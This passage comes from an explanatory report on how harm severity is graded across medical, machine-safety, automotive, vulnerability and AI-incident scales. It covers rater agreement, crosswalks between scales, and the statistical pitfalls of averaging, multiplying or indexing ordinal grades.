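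Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams sometimes assumed the worst outcome, while the staff had seen what happened to the patient. Both grades could therefore be right, the teams' for potential severity and the staff's for actual severity.

In the prison study, the researchers and the general practitioners disagreed about whether any harm had occurred. The researchers reviewed 335 of the cases themselves and agreed with the practitioners on 69% (kappa = 0.37). The practitioners often reported harm where the researchers saw poor care that hadn't hurt the patient.

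Finally, some raters are stricter than others. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers used a six-point scale to judge whether each of 319 cases was an adverse event or the result of the patient's disease. Although they all read the same cases, four reviewers had a median score of 1 and another had a median of 5. They were judging the cause of the harm rather than its severity, and judging cause may leave more room for personal opinion. In the study of nine trained clinicians, who graded severity, differences in strictness had only a small effect compared with real differences between the cases.

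### What reduces disagreement?

Better definitions of the grades help raters agree if they remove a contradiction. In the machine safety experiment, average agreement was 70% on the four-grade scale with overlapping definitions and 89% on the one without a known flaw. But new wording doesn't always help, as AHRQ's revision shows. A committee that rewrites a scale should test the new version on cases near the boundaries, such as a simple fracture, because raters will probably agree about a bruise or a death whatever the wording.

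The evidence that training improves agreement is weak. The nine clinicians reached a kappa of 0.51 after their training session, the same as the managers in the first AHRQ survey. The two groups graded different cases, so this comparison can't rule out a benefit. Almost all the Korean nurses (98.6%) had received patient safety training and still disagreed widely. However, only 63% said it had covered the grades and criteria for reporting incidents. Lee and colleagues recommend training in how to grade harm, but they didn't test it.

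CVSS users who had taken FIRST's online course were no more accurate than other users. But very few had taken it (11 of the 196 surveyed had completed the course for version 3.1), so the survey could easily have missed a real benefit.

Consulting the guidance while scoring looks more promising. Participants who said they normally used the CVSS documents during an assessment did better than those who didn't, by about 0.4 standard deviations. About 30% of the participants had never read the documents. Careful people may be more likely to look things up, so the guidance may not explain the whole difference. But putting each definition next to the field where the rater enters the grade takes little effort and is worth trying.

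Experience has mixed effects. On the revised AHRQ scale, kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.58 when the researchers counted only more experienced raters. Among the nine clinicians, more experience didn't consistently improve reliability. The number of years people had used CVSS made no difference in the survey by Wunder and colleagues, but an earlier CVSS experiment by Allodi and others found that accuracy improved with experience.

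None of these studies compared a decision tree, such as the one in SSVC, with an ordinary severity scale. Narrow questions, such as whether the patient needed surgery, should help raters agree when the record contains the answers. But a yes-or-no question can be just as hard to agree on as a severity grade. The prison doctors only had to decide whether avoidable harm had occurred, and their kappa was the lowest of all.

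Panels can also agree on their assumptions before they start. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* told its panel to assume that each error reached the patient and happened only once, and gave them the baby's weight and diagnosis. Instructions like these prevent one judge from rating a single wrong dose while another assumes a week of wrong doses.

In *Validity and reliability of a method*, thirty doctors, nurses and pharmacists instead estimated how likely a medication error was to cause each of five levels of harm, and the researchers calculated a risk score from the answers. This lets a judge record that an error would probably be harmless but could kill. But it requires people to estimate probabilities, which the machine safety practitioners agreed on much less than severity.

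Using more raters has the clearest benefit. When several people grade a case independently, one unusually strict or careless rater has less effect on the average. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* projects an average reliability of 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, with more than two raters. This reliability measures how well the combined grades distinguish cases, so it can be high even when individual raters often choose different grades.

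A standard formula estimates how much each additional rater helps. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has this reliability:

- Reliability of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the figure of 0.85 applies to three raters, r is about 0.65, and the formula gives 0.79 for two raters and 0.88 for four. The second rater adds 0.14, the third 0.06 and the fourth 0.03. If a database's budget is limited, it would therefore be better to have two people grade every serious case than to have four people grade half of them.

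Studies of medication errors often use larger panels. Dean and Barber, who developed a scale for the potential harm of such errors, recommended at least four experienced judges, according to *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates*. With a panel of five, the reliability coefficient was 0.859, above the usual minimum of 0.8.

Raters can also discuss their disagreements and settle on one grade, as the MIT reviewers did. Discussion can correct simple mistakes, but one group's consensus doesn't show that another group would agree. The members of each antibiotic team agreed on every score, yet the two teams' results differed greatly. Raters should therefore record their independent grades before they talk, so readers can see how much they disagreed.

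### Is rough agreement good enough?

Many people who use severity grades only want to separate urgent cases from the rest, so they can defend using an imperfect scale. About three quarters of the CVSS users found it useful for managing vulnerabilities, even though most of them knew that scores depend on who calculates them. One valued it as rough guidance, and another called it the best measure the industry has for communicating severity.

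The evidence on injuries supports this defence for the most severe harms. Across the six machine safety scales, an average of 96% of practitioners agreed on the amputation and 94% on the robot that might kill someone, compared with 67% on the simple fracture. The nine clinicians also agreed most about deaths. A factory that wants to deal with potentially fatal machines before those that cause bruises can use almost any of the six scales.

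The defence is weaker when the line between urgent and other cases falls in the middle of the scale, or when nobody knows what harm followed. If a hospital investigated only incidents in the top grade, 36% of the Korean nurses would have sent the mislabelled specimen for investigation. The two antibiotic teams were also trying only to separate urgent problems from the rest, and they chose completely different problems as urgent.

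Of the four invented cases, the broken arm and the seizure are the most likely to be borderline, so they need a second rater. A second rating of the ventilation agent case is useful only if both raters grade the same outcome.

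## Does the same grade mean the same harm on different scales?

Some scales match up well, but many grades that share a name cover very different harms, so even two raters who agree on every case can mislead a reader who is used to a different scale. A researcher combining factory logs, hospital records and AI incident databases needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the grades of one scale to those of another.

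### The four cases on nine scales

The crosswalk below gives the actual severity of each of the four invented cases on every scale, including scales intended for other fields.

This section adds three scales to those covered earlier. Two are among the six that Gauthier and colleagues tested on practitioners. One is a company's scale for its own machines, and the other is from the railway standard IEC 62278. The third scale comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own.

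| Scale | Broken arm | Seizure | Pedestrian's death | Ventilation shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1, machine controls | S1 | S1 | S2 | No grade |
| TR R15.306, robots | S2, moderate | S2, moderate | S3, serious | No grade |
| Company scale, machines | Marginal or critical | Marginal or critical | Catastrophic | Negligible |
| IEC 62278, railways | Marginal or critical | Marginal or critical | Critical | Insignificant at most |
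| ISO/TR 24971, medical devices | Serious | Serious | Catastrophic | Negligible at most |
| WHO, patients | Moderate | Moderate | Death | None |
| IEC 61508, control systems | Negligible or marginal | Negligible or marginal | Critical | Negligible |
| CSET's first taxonomy, AI incidents | Moderate | Moderate or severe | Severe | Moderate, if anyone was nearly injured |
| Delphi study, AI risks | Minor | Minor | Substantial | Negligible |

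CVSS has no row because none of the four cases involved an attacker.

The scales differ most visibly on the broken arm, which is "minor" in the Delphi study, "moderate" under TR R15.306 and "serious" under ISO/TR 24971. The pedestrian's death gets the top grade on five scales and the second-highest on three, but only a middle grade in the Delphi study. The ventilation shutdown is at or near the bottom of every scale except CSET's first, where a near injury counts as much as an injury.

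None of the nine scales clearly ranks the broken arm above or below the seizure. The two harms may still differ in severity, because most of these scales have only one or two grades between a trivial injury and a death.

Numbers can be even more misleading than words, because a "1" could mean that a worker died or that nobody was hurt. The company numbers its grades from 4 (negligible) to 1 (catastrophic), while the Delphi study numbers them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

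Some grades can be converted in only one direction. The two lower grades in TR R15.306 cover injuries that normally heal, so both become S1 under ISO 13849-1, and the top grade becomes S2. An S1 can't be converted back because it could be a bruise or a broken arm.

Grades on other pairs of scales can't be converted in either direction. ISO/TR 24971 rates every permanent impairment "critical", whereas the WHO scale divides lasting harm between "moderate" and "severe". A patient who needed a life-saving operation and recovered completely could be "severe" on the WHO scale but only "serious" under ISO/TR 24971.

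### What "catastrophic" means

"Catastrophic" means a death on the company's scale and in ISO/TR 24971. In IEC 62278, a railway standard, one death is only "critical", and "catastrophic" requires several deaths, several severe injuries or major damage to the environment. An accident that crushes two passengers' legs can therefore get a higher grade than one that kills a passenger.

In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" physical harm means more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite another forecasting study that set the threshold at 800 million deaths. In aviation, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the grade below "catastrophic" is "hazardous", even though most other safety standards keep hazards and severity separate.

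The scales differ because people write each one to cover the range of harm its users face. A factory rarely has an accident that kills several people, so its scale can end at one death. A railway has to distinguish a death on the track from a derailment that kills 80, but both would be "catastrophic" on the factory's scale. Almost every factory injury would be "minor" or lower on the Delphi scale, and a factory would probably never use the top two grades.

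The meaning of a forecast depends on how it defines "catastrophic". The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. For dangerous AI capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. A safety engineer who took "catastrophic" to mean one death would find these figures far too low, since AI systems have already been involved in deaths. Forecasters in the studies with the 800 million threshold gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute their higher figures partly to their lower threshold.

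MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* gives the full scale that the experts used. It covers ten kinds of harm, two of which are shown here:

| Grade | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Less than $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
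| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The grades are very wide at the top. The two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, would be "severe", and so would a disaster that killed 900,000. Lower down, "casualties" is ambiguous because the word often includes injured people. If an accident injured 60 people and killed nobody, one expert could reasonably call it "minor" and another "substantial".

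The financial column also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for grade 4 and too small for grade 5. Gauthier and colleagues warn against such gaps in machine safety scales. This one probably matters little when forecasting entire categories of risk, but it would be a problem for anyone using the scale to grade incidents.

### Thirty-one tools and one robot

Differences like these can affect decisions about real machines. *Experimental Analysis of 31 Risk Estimation Tools Applied to Safety of Machinery* (Gauthier, Lambert and Chinniah, 2012) applied 31 tools to the same 20 hazardous situations. The tools came from standards, safety guides and companies, and each combined severity with at least one factor related to probability.

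Each scenario had a picture and a fixed description of the possible harm, the exposure and the worker's chance of avoiding it. Two teams of researchers applied the tools independently and then settled their few disagreements. The results therefore varied mainly because of the tools, not the people using them.

The tools had between 2 and 15 risk levels. To compare them, the researchers assumed that each tool's levels were evenly spaced and that its highest level stood for 100%. A tool with three levels could therefore give 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%.

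Scenario B involved no threat to life. Its results ranged from 14.3% to 100%, with 11 tools rating it at their lowest risk level and four at their highest. Scenario S was the lathe robot that practitioners later graded in the 2018 experiment. Sixteen tools rated it at their highest risk level and one at its lowest.

That tool reserves its top severity grade for several deaths. It also gave its lowest risk level to the other three scenarios from the 2018 experiment, so the robot that might kill a worker got the same rating as the punching machine that might bruise one. A factory relying on this tool would have no reason to deal with the robot first.

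The assumption that levels are evenly spaced accounts for some of the variation. The lowest possible rating is 50% on a tool with two levels and 14.3% on a tool with seven. If a tool spread the scenarios evenly over its levels, the average would be 75% with two levels, 62.5% with four and 57% with seven. Gauthier and colleagues recommend at least four risk levels, partly because tools with fewer gave higher averages, but converting levels to percentages this way would produce that pattern even if the tools were equally strict.

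The number of levels can't explain the result for the robot, though. Two tools with four levels each disagreed completely, as one gave the robot the lowest level and the other, from an Australian and New Zealand standard, gave it the highest.

The experiment compared risk levels, which depend only partly on severity. Two tools could give the robot's blow the same severity grade but different risk levels because they treat exposure or avoidance differently. Similarly, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, notes that a car hazard in the highest severity class can have a low overall rating if the dangerous situation is rare or drivers can easily control it.

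The severity scales contributed to some of the differences. One tool had only two grades, so losing a fingertip counted the same as dying. Three tools, including the one from IEC 62278, required several deaths for their highest grade. Gauthier and colleagues consider such tools unsuitable for ordinary machines, even when the tools' stated scope includes those machines, because using them could delay or prevent protective measures.

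### One person, one accident or five years

Even if every scale used the same words, the grades could describe different things. The WHO scale grades the harm to one patient, IEC 62278 grades a whole accident, and CVSS grades a software flaw.

Suppose a driverless bus crashes and 12 passengers each break an arm. A hospital using the WHO scale would record 12 cases of moderate harm. An investigator using IEC 62278 could call the crash "catastrophic" because it caused several severe injuries. Both ratings would be right, but to convert the hospital's grades into the investigator's, a researcher would need to know that the 12 patients were in the same crash.

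A grade also depends on whether it covers a single incident or all the harm over a period. Saeri and colleagues asked about all the harm a risk might cause over five years. The AI Incident Tracker grades incidents individually, so, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns, it doesn't capture harms that build up over many events. If driverless cars killed 200 pedestrians in separate collisions over five years, each collision would be "substantial" by the Delphi anchors, but the total would be "severe".

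The tracker's scale and the Delphi scale both have five grades from negligible to catastrophic, and both draw on CSET's work. A reader could easily compare an incident's grade with the experts' forecast and conclude that the incident was far below the level of harm that worried the experts, although hundreds of similar incidents together might reach that level.

### Deaths, money and data

On scales that cover several kinds of harm, a 3 for physical harm and a 3 for lost money may not be equally bad. Mylius does not claim that they are, even for the MIT tracker's own grades.

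In the Delphi anchors, grade 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million. Grade 5 starts at about a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is about $100,000 per death. Treating the deaths and financial losses at each grade as equivalent would therefore mean valuing a life ten times as highly in a small accident as in a global disaster.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same grade may not mean the same harm on different scales. For example, they suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though a takeover and one million deaths are both anchors for grade 5.

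The experts also had to choose the highest grade when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. They gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Some may have been thinking of financial losses or damage to democracy, so the figure can't be read as the probability of a million deaths.

IEC 62278 has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An accident graded "critical" could have killed a passenger, or it could have spilled chemicals and hurt nobody. The MIT tracker's separate grades avoid this problem.

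### The Abbreviated Injury Scale as a common yardstick

For injuries alone, the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) is the best candidate for a common scale. Hospitals, crash investigators and researchers in many countries already use it. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM) maintains the scale, which dates from 1969.

AAAM's *AIS FAQ's* describes it as a measure of single injuries. A coder looks up the type and location of an injury in a dictionary, which gives its grade. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Injury scoring* lists the six grades:

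1. Minor
2. Moderate
3. Serious
4. Severe
5. Critical
6. Maximal (currently untreatable)

A rater has much less to decide when matching an injury to a dictionary entry for a particular fracture than when applying a word such as "serious". But the names of the grades still vary. The hospital guide *Injury Severity Scoring* calls grade 5 "severe", which is usually the name for grade 4, so quoting the number is safer. The edition matters too. AAAM recommends the 2015 version, while the NSW guide describes hospitals that use the 2008 update.

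Many accident victims have more than one injury. The simplest summary is the highest AIS grade, called the Maximum AIS or MAIS. Trauma hospitals also use the Injury Severity Score, which adds the squares of the highest grades in three body regions.

According to AAAM's *Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)*, the European Commission and national road safety officials agreed in 2013 to define a serious road injury as MAIS 3 or higher. A simple forearm fracture is normally rated 2, so the lathe worker's broken arm would not be serious by that definition, although it is "serious" under ISO/TR 24971.

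#### From injuries to car safety classes

ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has four severity classes for the harm a hazard could cause, which engineers can base on AIS. The table shortens NHTSA's quotation of the classes and includes the standard's example of how to assign them.

| Class | Possible harm | Example criterion |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Less than a 10% probability of AIS 1 or higher |
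| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% probability of AIS 1 or higher |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% probability of AIS 3 or higher |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% probability of AIS 5 or higher |

If a hazard meets more than one criterion, the highest class applies. The percentages describe how likely each level of injury is once the crash happens, not how likely the crash is.

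This gives raters a cut-off, which "worst credible outcome" lacks. According to Monfort and Mueller's injury curves, a pedestrian hit at 20 mph has about a 19% chance of a serious injury or worse, so the collision is at least S2. At 35 mph, the chance of death is about 17%, which points to S3.

The label "S2", which already has different meanings in TR R15.306 and ISO 13849-1, therefore has a third one in ISO 26262.

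Waymo used the ISO 26262 classes to report both real and simulated collisions involving its self-driving cars. The simulated ones were collisions that might have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over. Waymo estimated the probability of injury using each vehicle's change in speed and the direction of the force. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports no collisions in S2 or S3.

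S1 covers everything from a 10% chance of a bruise to a nearly certain broken arm, which is too broad to be informative on its own. Waymo therefore divided S1 collisions by whether they were severe enough to set off an airbag. Eight were, and five of those were simulated.

*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) also adapts the classes, for remote driving, where a person steers a car from elsewhere. It keeps S0 to S3 for injuries so that its results can be compared with accident statistics. It puts breaches of traffic rules and unnecessary interventions in separate classes so that a traffic offence isn't mistaken for a mild injury.

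Even classes assigned under the same standard may not be comparable. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* notes that the AIS criteria are only an example, and that engineers may use MAIS or the Injury Severity Score instead. They also have to make many assumptions of their own.

#### Police codes and hospital records

Many crash records contain no AIS grade because no hospital coder has seen the victim's notes. US police reports generally use a five-letter scale called KABCO:

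- **K:** killed
- **A:** suspected serious injury
- **B:** suspected minor injury
- **C:** possible injury
- **O:** no apparent injury

A police officer chooses the letter from what is visible or what people say at the scene. A hospital coder chooses the AIS grade later, using scans and a diagnosis. Someone with a bleeding scalp may look badly hurt but need only stitches, while someone with internal bleeding may at first complain only of a sore stomach. The officer could reasonably choose A for the first person and C for the second, but the second would get the higher AIS grade.

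No fixed table for converting letters to AIS grades can correct such errors, because people with the same letter can have very different injuries. A researcher can link police reports to hospital records to estimate how AIS grades are distributed within each letter. This can improve an estimate of injury severity across thousands of crashes, but it won't show how badly a particular pedestrian was hurt.

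#### What AIS leaves out

AIS is a poor guide to lasting disability. *Injury Severity Scoring* explains that its grades represent threat to life and aren't meant as a comprehensive measure of severity. AIS ranks a ruptured spleen above a lost finger because the spleen injury can kill within hours and the finger injury rarely threatens life. But many patients recover well from a ruptured spleen, while the loss of a finger is permanent, so ISO 13849-1 would put the finger in its top grade and could put a spleen that heals in the lower one.

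It also covers physical injuries rather than illness. A rater may find no damaged body part to code for the patient who had a seizure after an overdose, or for someone whose cancer grew because an AI system missed it. For many harms medical AI could cause, a rater would need another scale, such as the WHO's.

Death needs its own field because an AIS grade doesn't record whether the patient died. AAAM stresses that grade 6 is for specific injuries and isn't a code for death. The pedestrian in the third case might have had a grade 4 or 5 head injury, and another person with the same injury and the same grade might have survived.

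AAAM owns the copyright in the AIS codebook and sells training in how to use it, so it has a financial interest in advising every country to adopt AIS. A more serious practical problem for AI incident databases is that news reports rarely contain enough medical detail. Coders would probably have to give many injuries a 9, the AIS code for injuries without enough detail to grade.

AIS doesn't add up the harm to several people. If one driverless bus crash leaves ten passengers with MAIS 2 injuries and another leaves one passenger with a MAIS 4 injury, rating each crash by its highest grade makes the second look worse. An incident record can avoid this by listing how many people were injured at each MAIS level and, separately, how many died.

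## What goes wrong when severity grades are averaged or added?

The numbers chosen for the severity grades can change the result when someone compares two factories, or this year's AI incidents with last year's, by average grade. This can happen even if every rater agrees on every incident.

### Six injuries at two factories

Suppose two factories each have three robot accidents. A safety manager grades each accident on the five-grade example scale from ISO/TR 24971, numbered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Factory A's accidents cause three broken arms, which all need treatment and heal. Factory B's accidents cause brief discomfort, a sprain that heals without treatment, and a death.

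| Numbers for the five grades | Factory A | Mean | Factory B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 5 | 2.7 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 1, 2, 8 | 3.7 |
| 1, 2, 5, 20, 100 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 1, 2, 100 | 34.3 |

With the usual numbering, where a death is graded 5, factory A has the higher mean and looks worse. If the manager numbers a death 8 instead, factory B looks worse, although the injuries and their order of severity are the same. Factory B's mean becomes the higher one once the number for a death passes 6. Adding the grades has the same problem, since factory A's total stays at 9 while factory B's rises from 8 to 11.

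Some comparisons never reverse under a renumbering that keeps the grades in order. If factory B's grades were 3, 4 and 5, each of its injuries would be at least as bad as the matching one at factory A, so no such renumbering could make A look worse. In the original example, the result depends on the numbering because factory B has the worst injury but also the two mildest.

### The dispute over averages

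Stevens judged a statistic by whether it stays valid under every renumbering the scale allows. The mean of ordinal grades fails this test, but many statisticians reject the test.

The best-known objection to forbidding such averages is a parable. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) describes a retired professor who sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The numbers only tell players apart, so averaging them seems pointless. But the first-year students complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician finds that their mean is 50.3, while the machine's original stock had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The chance of drawing such an unusual sample at random is less than 1 in 100, so someone has probably tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that nobody can add football numbers, the statistician answers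 that the arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

In *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) reply that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The average measures the machine's bias towards low or high numbers. They argue that this bias lies on an interval scale, so the calculation is consistent with Stevens's rule.

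The same distinction applies to severity grades. Suppose the MIT tracker's team regrades the same incidents with a new language model and the average falls from 1.4 to 1.2. The team can safely conclude that the new model tends to give lower grades than the old one, because that conclusion is about the rater. But comparing the two factories means comparing their injuries, so the distances between the grades matter.

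Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, make a broader case against choosing statistics by type of scale. They argue that the type depends partly on the question being asked. At one reception, guests received numbered tickets in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won the raffle. People only had to match the number to see who had won, but one guest also used it to estimate attendance, remarking that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room.

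They also point out that real measurements are rarely perfect. If a slightly faulty instrument records equal steps as a little unequal, treating its readings only as ranks would lose much of the information. They think analysts should look for patterns first and then check whether the scale their conclusion requires is plausible.

The factory comparison fails even this more lenient check. Factory A has the higher mean only if the gap in severity between a moment's discomfort and a broken arm, plus the gap between a sprain and a broken arm, is larger than the gap between a broken arm and a death, and few people would accept that.

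Other defenders of averages rely on evidence that they work in practice. Much of this evidence concerns Likert scales, on which people choose an answer such as "agree" or "strongly agree". Norman's 2010 review of the controversy, *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, used real and simulated data to argue that parametric tests, such as the t test for comparing two means, can be used with ordinal data and are generally more robust than the alternatives. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* endorses this review. A simulation study, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, also favours parametric tests, finding that they lost only a modest amount of power (the chance of detecting a real difference) when data weren't normally distributed.

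Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, came to the opposite conclusion. They looked at every article in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert". All those that analysed ordinal data had treated the grades as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke showed that this can produce three kinds of error:

- a difference between groups where none exists
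- no difference where one does exist
- a difference in the wrong direction, so that the group with the lower true mean appears to have the higher one

They found no sure way to detect these errors while still treating the grades as numbers. Averaging several ordinal ratings didn't help either, so adding raters can't correct for unequal steps between severity grades.

Both sides could be right about different data. Averages can work fairly well if the steps on the scale are roughly equal and the answers are spread across it, as they may be in a survey of opinions. Severity grades often meet neither condition. Most grades in the MIT tracker are at the bottom of the scale, and the steps on some scales are very large. In the Delphi study of AI risks, grade 3 for physical harm covers 1 to 99 casualties and grade 5 covers more than a million deaths. If one event hurt nobody and another killed two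 million people, their mean grade would be 3, the same as for two events that killed one person each.

### Multiplying grades

Renumbering can also change the order of risk priority numbers, the products of scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. Suppose a team compares two possible failures of the dosing system from the second case:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
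|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal overdose | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Late dose that causes brief nausea | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

The team would fix the late dose first. If the top three severity grades were numbered 20, 30 and 40 instead of 8, 9 and 10, the grades would stay in the same order, but the overdose would score 180 and come first.

Multiplication also hides large differences. Three scores from 1 to 10 can be combined in 1,000 ways but give only 120 different products. A failure with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets a 60, and so does one with scores of 3, 5 and 4, although the first could kill and the second might cause a rash.

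Multiplying grades also magnifies small disagreements between raters. In Shebl's hospital study, two teams' risk priority numbers for the same 17 failures added up to 1,165 and 4,518. A team would reach the lower total by scoring every factor about 4.1 and the higher total by scoring every factor about 6.4, so a gap of a little over two grades per factor is enough to make one total nearly four times the other.

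Risk matrices avoid explicit multiplication, but Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. If severe harms tend to be rare, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

For example, suppose a factory rates hazards with a small matrix. A hazard is low risk if an accident has less than a 50% chance of happening in a year and would lead to less than 50 days of lost work. If one of the two figures is 50 or more, the risk is medium, and if both are, it is high.

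- **Hazard X** has a 10% chance of costing 65 days. Its rating is medium, and its expected loss is 6.5 days a year.
- **Hazard Y** has a 40% chance of costing 35 days. Its rating is low, and its expected loss is 14 days a year.

The factory would deal with X first, although Y's expected loss is more than twice as large. For both hazards, the percentage and the number of days add up to 75. If that were true of all the factory's hazards, every hazard rated medium would have a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low.

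Tables and multiplied scores can still prompt a team to discuss its hazards. The CVSS formula also does arithmetic with ordered categories, and its defenders rely on it only for ranking. That defence requires evidence that the ranking is right, which is rarely available for a factory's matrix or a hospital's list of risk priority numbers.

### An index that adds five scores

Failure-First, which catalogs incidents involving robots and other physical AI systems, created the Embodied AI Incident Severity Index (EAISI) because existing databases don't give comparable severity scores. It says a security robot's fall into a fountain can appear in the same database as a pedestrian's death with nothing to show which was worse.

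The index adds five scores from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 20. The physical harm score is 0 for no harm, 1 for property damage, 3 for a serious injury such as a fracture, and 4 for one or more deaths. The other scores cover how many people or systems the incident affected, how autonomous the system was, how weak the rules for it are, and how likely the failure is to recur.

The table shows Failure-First's scores for two of its 38 incidents and illustrative scores for two of the invented cases. The illustration assumes that the car's failure was a known but uncommon problem in a partly regulated industry. It also assumes that no rules cover the ventilation agent and that the agent would make the same mistake whenever someone told it to save energy.

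| | Da Vinci surgical robot, adverse events | Delivery robots, vandalism and theft | Driverless car, pedestrian's death | Ventilation agent, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Scale | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weak governance | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Likely to recur | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **14** | **11** | **12** |

The surgical robot entry, which covers 25 years of reports and at least 274 deaths, gets the same score as the damage and theft of delivery robots. Failure-First attributes the high vandalism score to the index's multi-dimensional design, because robots in public places have little protection against attack. That may be a good reason to regulate these robots, but it doesn't make the vandalism as severe as the deaths. By the same arithmetic, the ventilation agent that hurt nobody scores higher than the car that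 killed someone.

Physical harm contributes less to the totals than some other scores do. It averages 1.9 across the 38 incidents, compared with 2.8 for weak governance and 3.2 for likelihood of recurrence.

Renumbering the grades can change the order here too. Injuries among Amazon warehouse workers whose pace is set by robots score 15, including 3 for physical harm, and the surgical robot scores 14. If a death counted as 6 instead of 4, the surgical robot would score 16 and rank above the warehouse injuries, which would still score 15.

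One analyst made all the ratings, and nobody has measured whether another would agree. This matters most when Failure-First averages the totals by type of system. Delivery robots average 11.8 and autonomous vehicles 11.6, with five incidents each. Summed over five incidents, that gap is one point, so changing one of the 50 scores behind the two averages could remove it.

Failure-First acknowledges that it had only one rater and recommends that two more analysts score every incident. It also suggests that some users, such as insurers, might want to give physical harm more weight. Readers who have the five separate scores don't need a total and can see at once which incidents killed people.

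### AI Harmonics and the hidden average

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) set out in *AI Harmonics* to rank types of AI harm without treating ordinal grades as quantities. Their measure, AIH, runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meant to indicate more serious types of harm. They say it depends only on the order of the severity levels, not on the distances between them.

AIH is the area under a curve. The incidents run along the horizontal axis from least to most severe. The curve's height at the end of each grade is that grade's rank divided by the number of grades, M. With five grades, the curve reaches one fifth at the end of the lowest grade, two fifths at the end of the next, and so on up to 1.

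The area can be worked out one grade at a time. The strip for the grade with rank k is as wide as that grade's share of the incidents. The curve rises in a straight line from (k − 1)/M to k/M, so the strip's average height is (k − 0.5)/M. Adding up the strips gives:

- AIH = sum of (share of incidents at rank k) × (k − 0.5) / M
- AIH = (mean rank − 0.5) / M

The measure is therefore the ordinary average of the ranks on a different scale. Giudici and colleagues applied it to the MIT tracker's data, in which the ratings run from 0 to 5. There are six possible ratings, and a rating of 0 has rank 1, so:

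- AIH = (mean rating + 0.5) / 6

If every incident were rated 1, AIH would be 1.5/6, or 0.25. The published AIH is 0.2499 for direct environmental harm, which corresponds to a mean rating of 0.999, and 0.2730 for direct physical harm, which corresponds to a mean rating of about 1.14.

AIH doesn't change if someone relabels the grades 1, 2, 5, 20 and 100, because it replaces the labels with ranks. But ranks are equally spaced, so AIH treats the steps between grades as equal, just as the ordinary mean does. It gives 0.50 for the factory with three broken arms and 0.43 for the factory whose harms include a death.

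Even unused grades can affect the result. Suppose a committee adds two new grades between "critical" and "catastrophic", and none of the six injuries falls into them. The death moves from rank 5 to rank 7. AIH is now 0.36 for factory A and 0.40 for factory B, which reverses the order of the factories even though the injuries are still ranked in the same order.

Vei and colleagues also describe AIH as a measure of how concentrated harm is at the severe end of the scale, but it can't distinguish concentrated harm from evenly spread harm with the same average rating. On the 0 to 5 scale, 100 incidents rated 3 give a value of 0.58, and so do 50 incidents rated 1 together with 50 rated 5.

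To check AIH, they compare it with the Criticality Index, an ordinal measure from research on cyber risk, and find that the two agree closely. But they also show that each can be calculated from the other with a linear formula, so the two always rank harms identically, and their agreement is not evidence that either ranking is right. The formula works only if the Criticality Index adds up incidents from the most severe grade down, but the printed definition starts from the least severe.

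In their main application, Vei and colleagues ranked groups of people instead of injuries. They used 816 annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository and ordered nine groups, with artists and content creators at the bottom, workers in the middle, and the general public at the top. Under this order, a bruise to a member of the public counts for more than a worker's death. They stress that the order is only illustrative and that users can choose their own.

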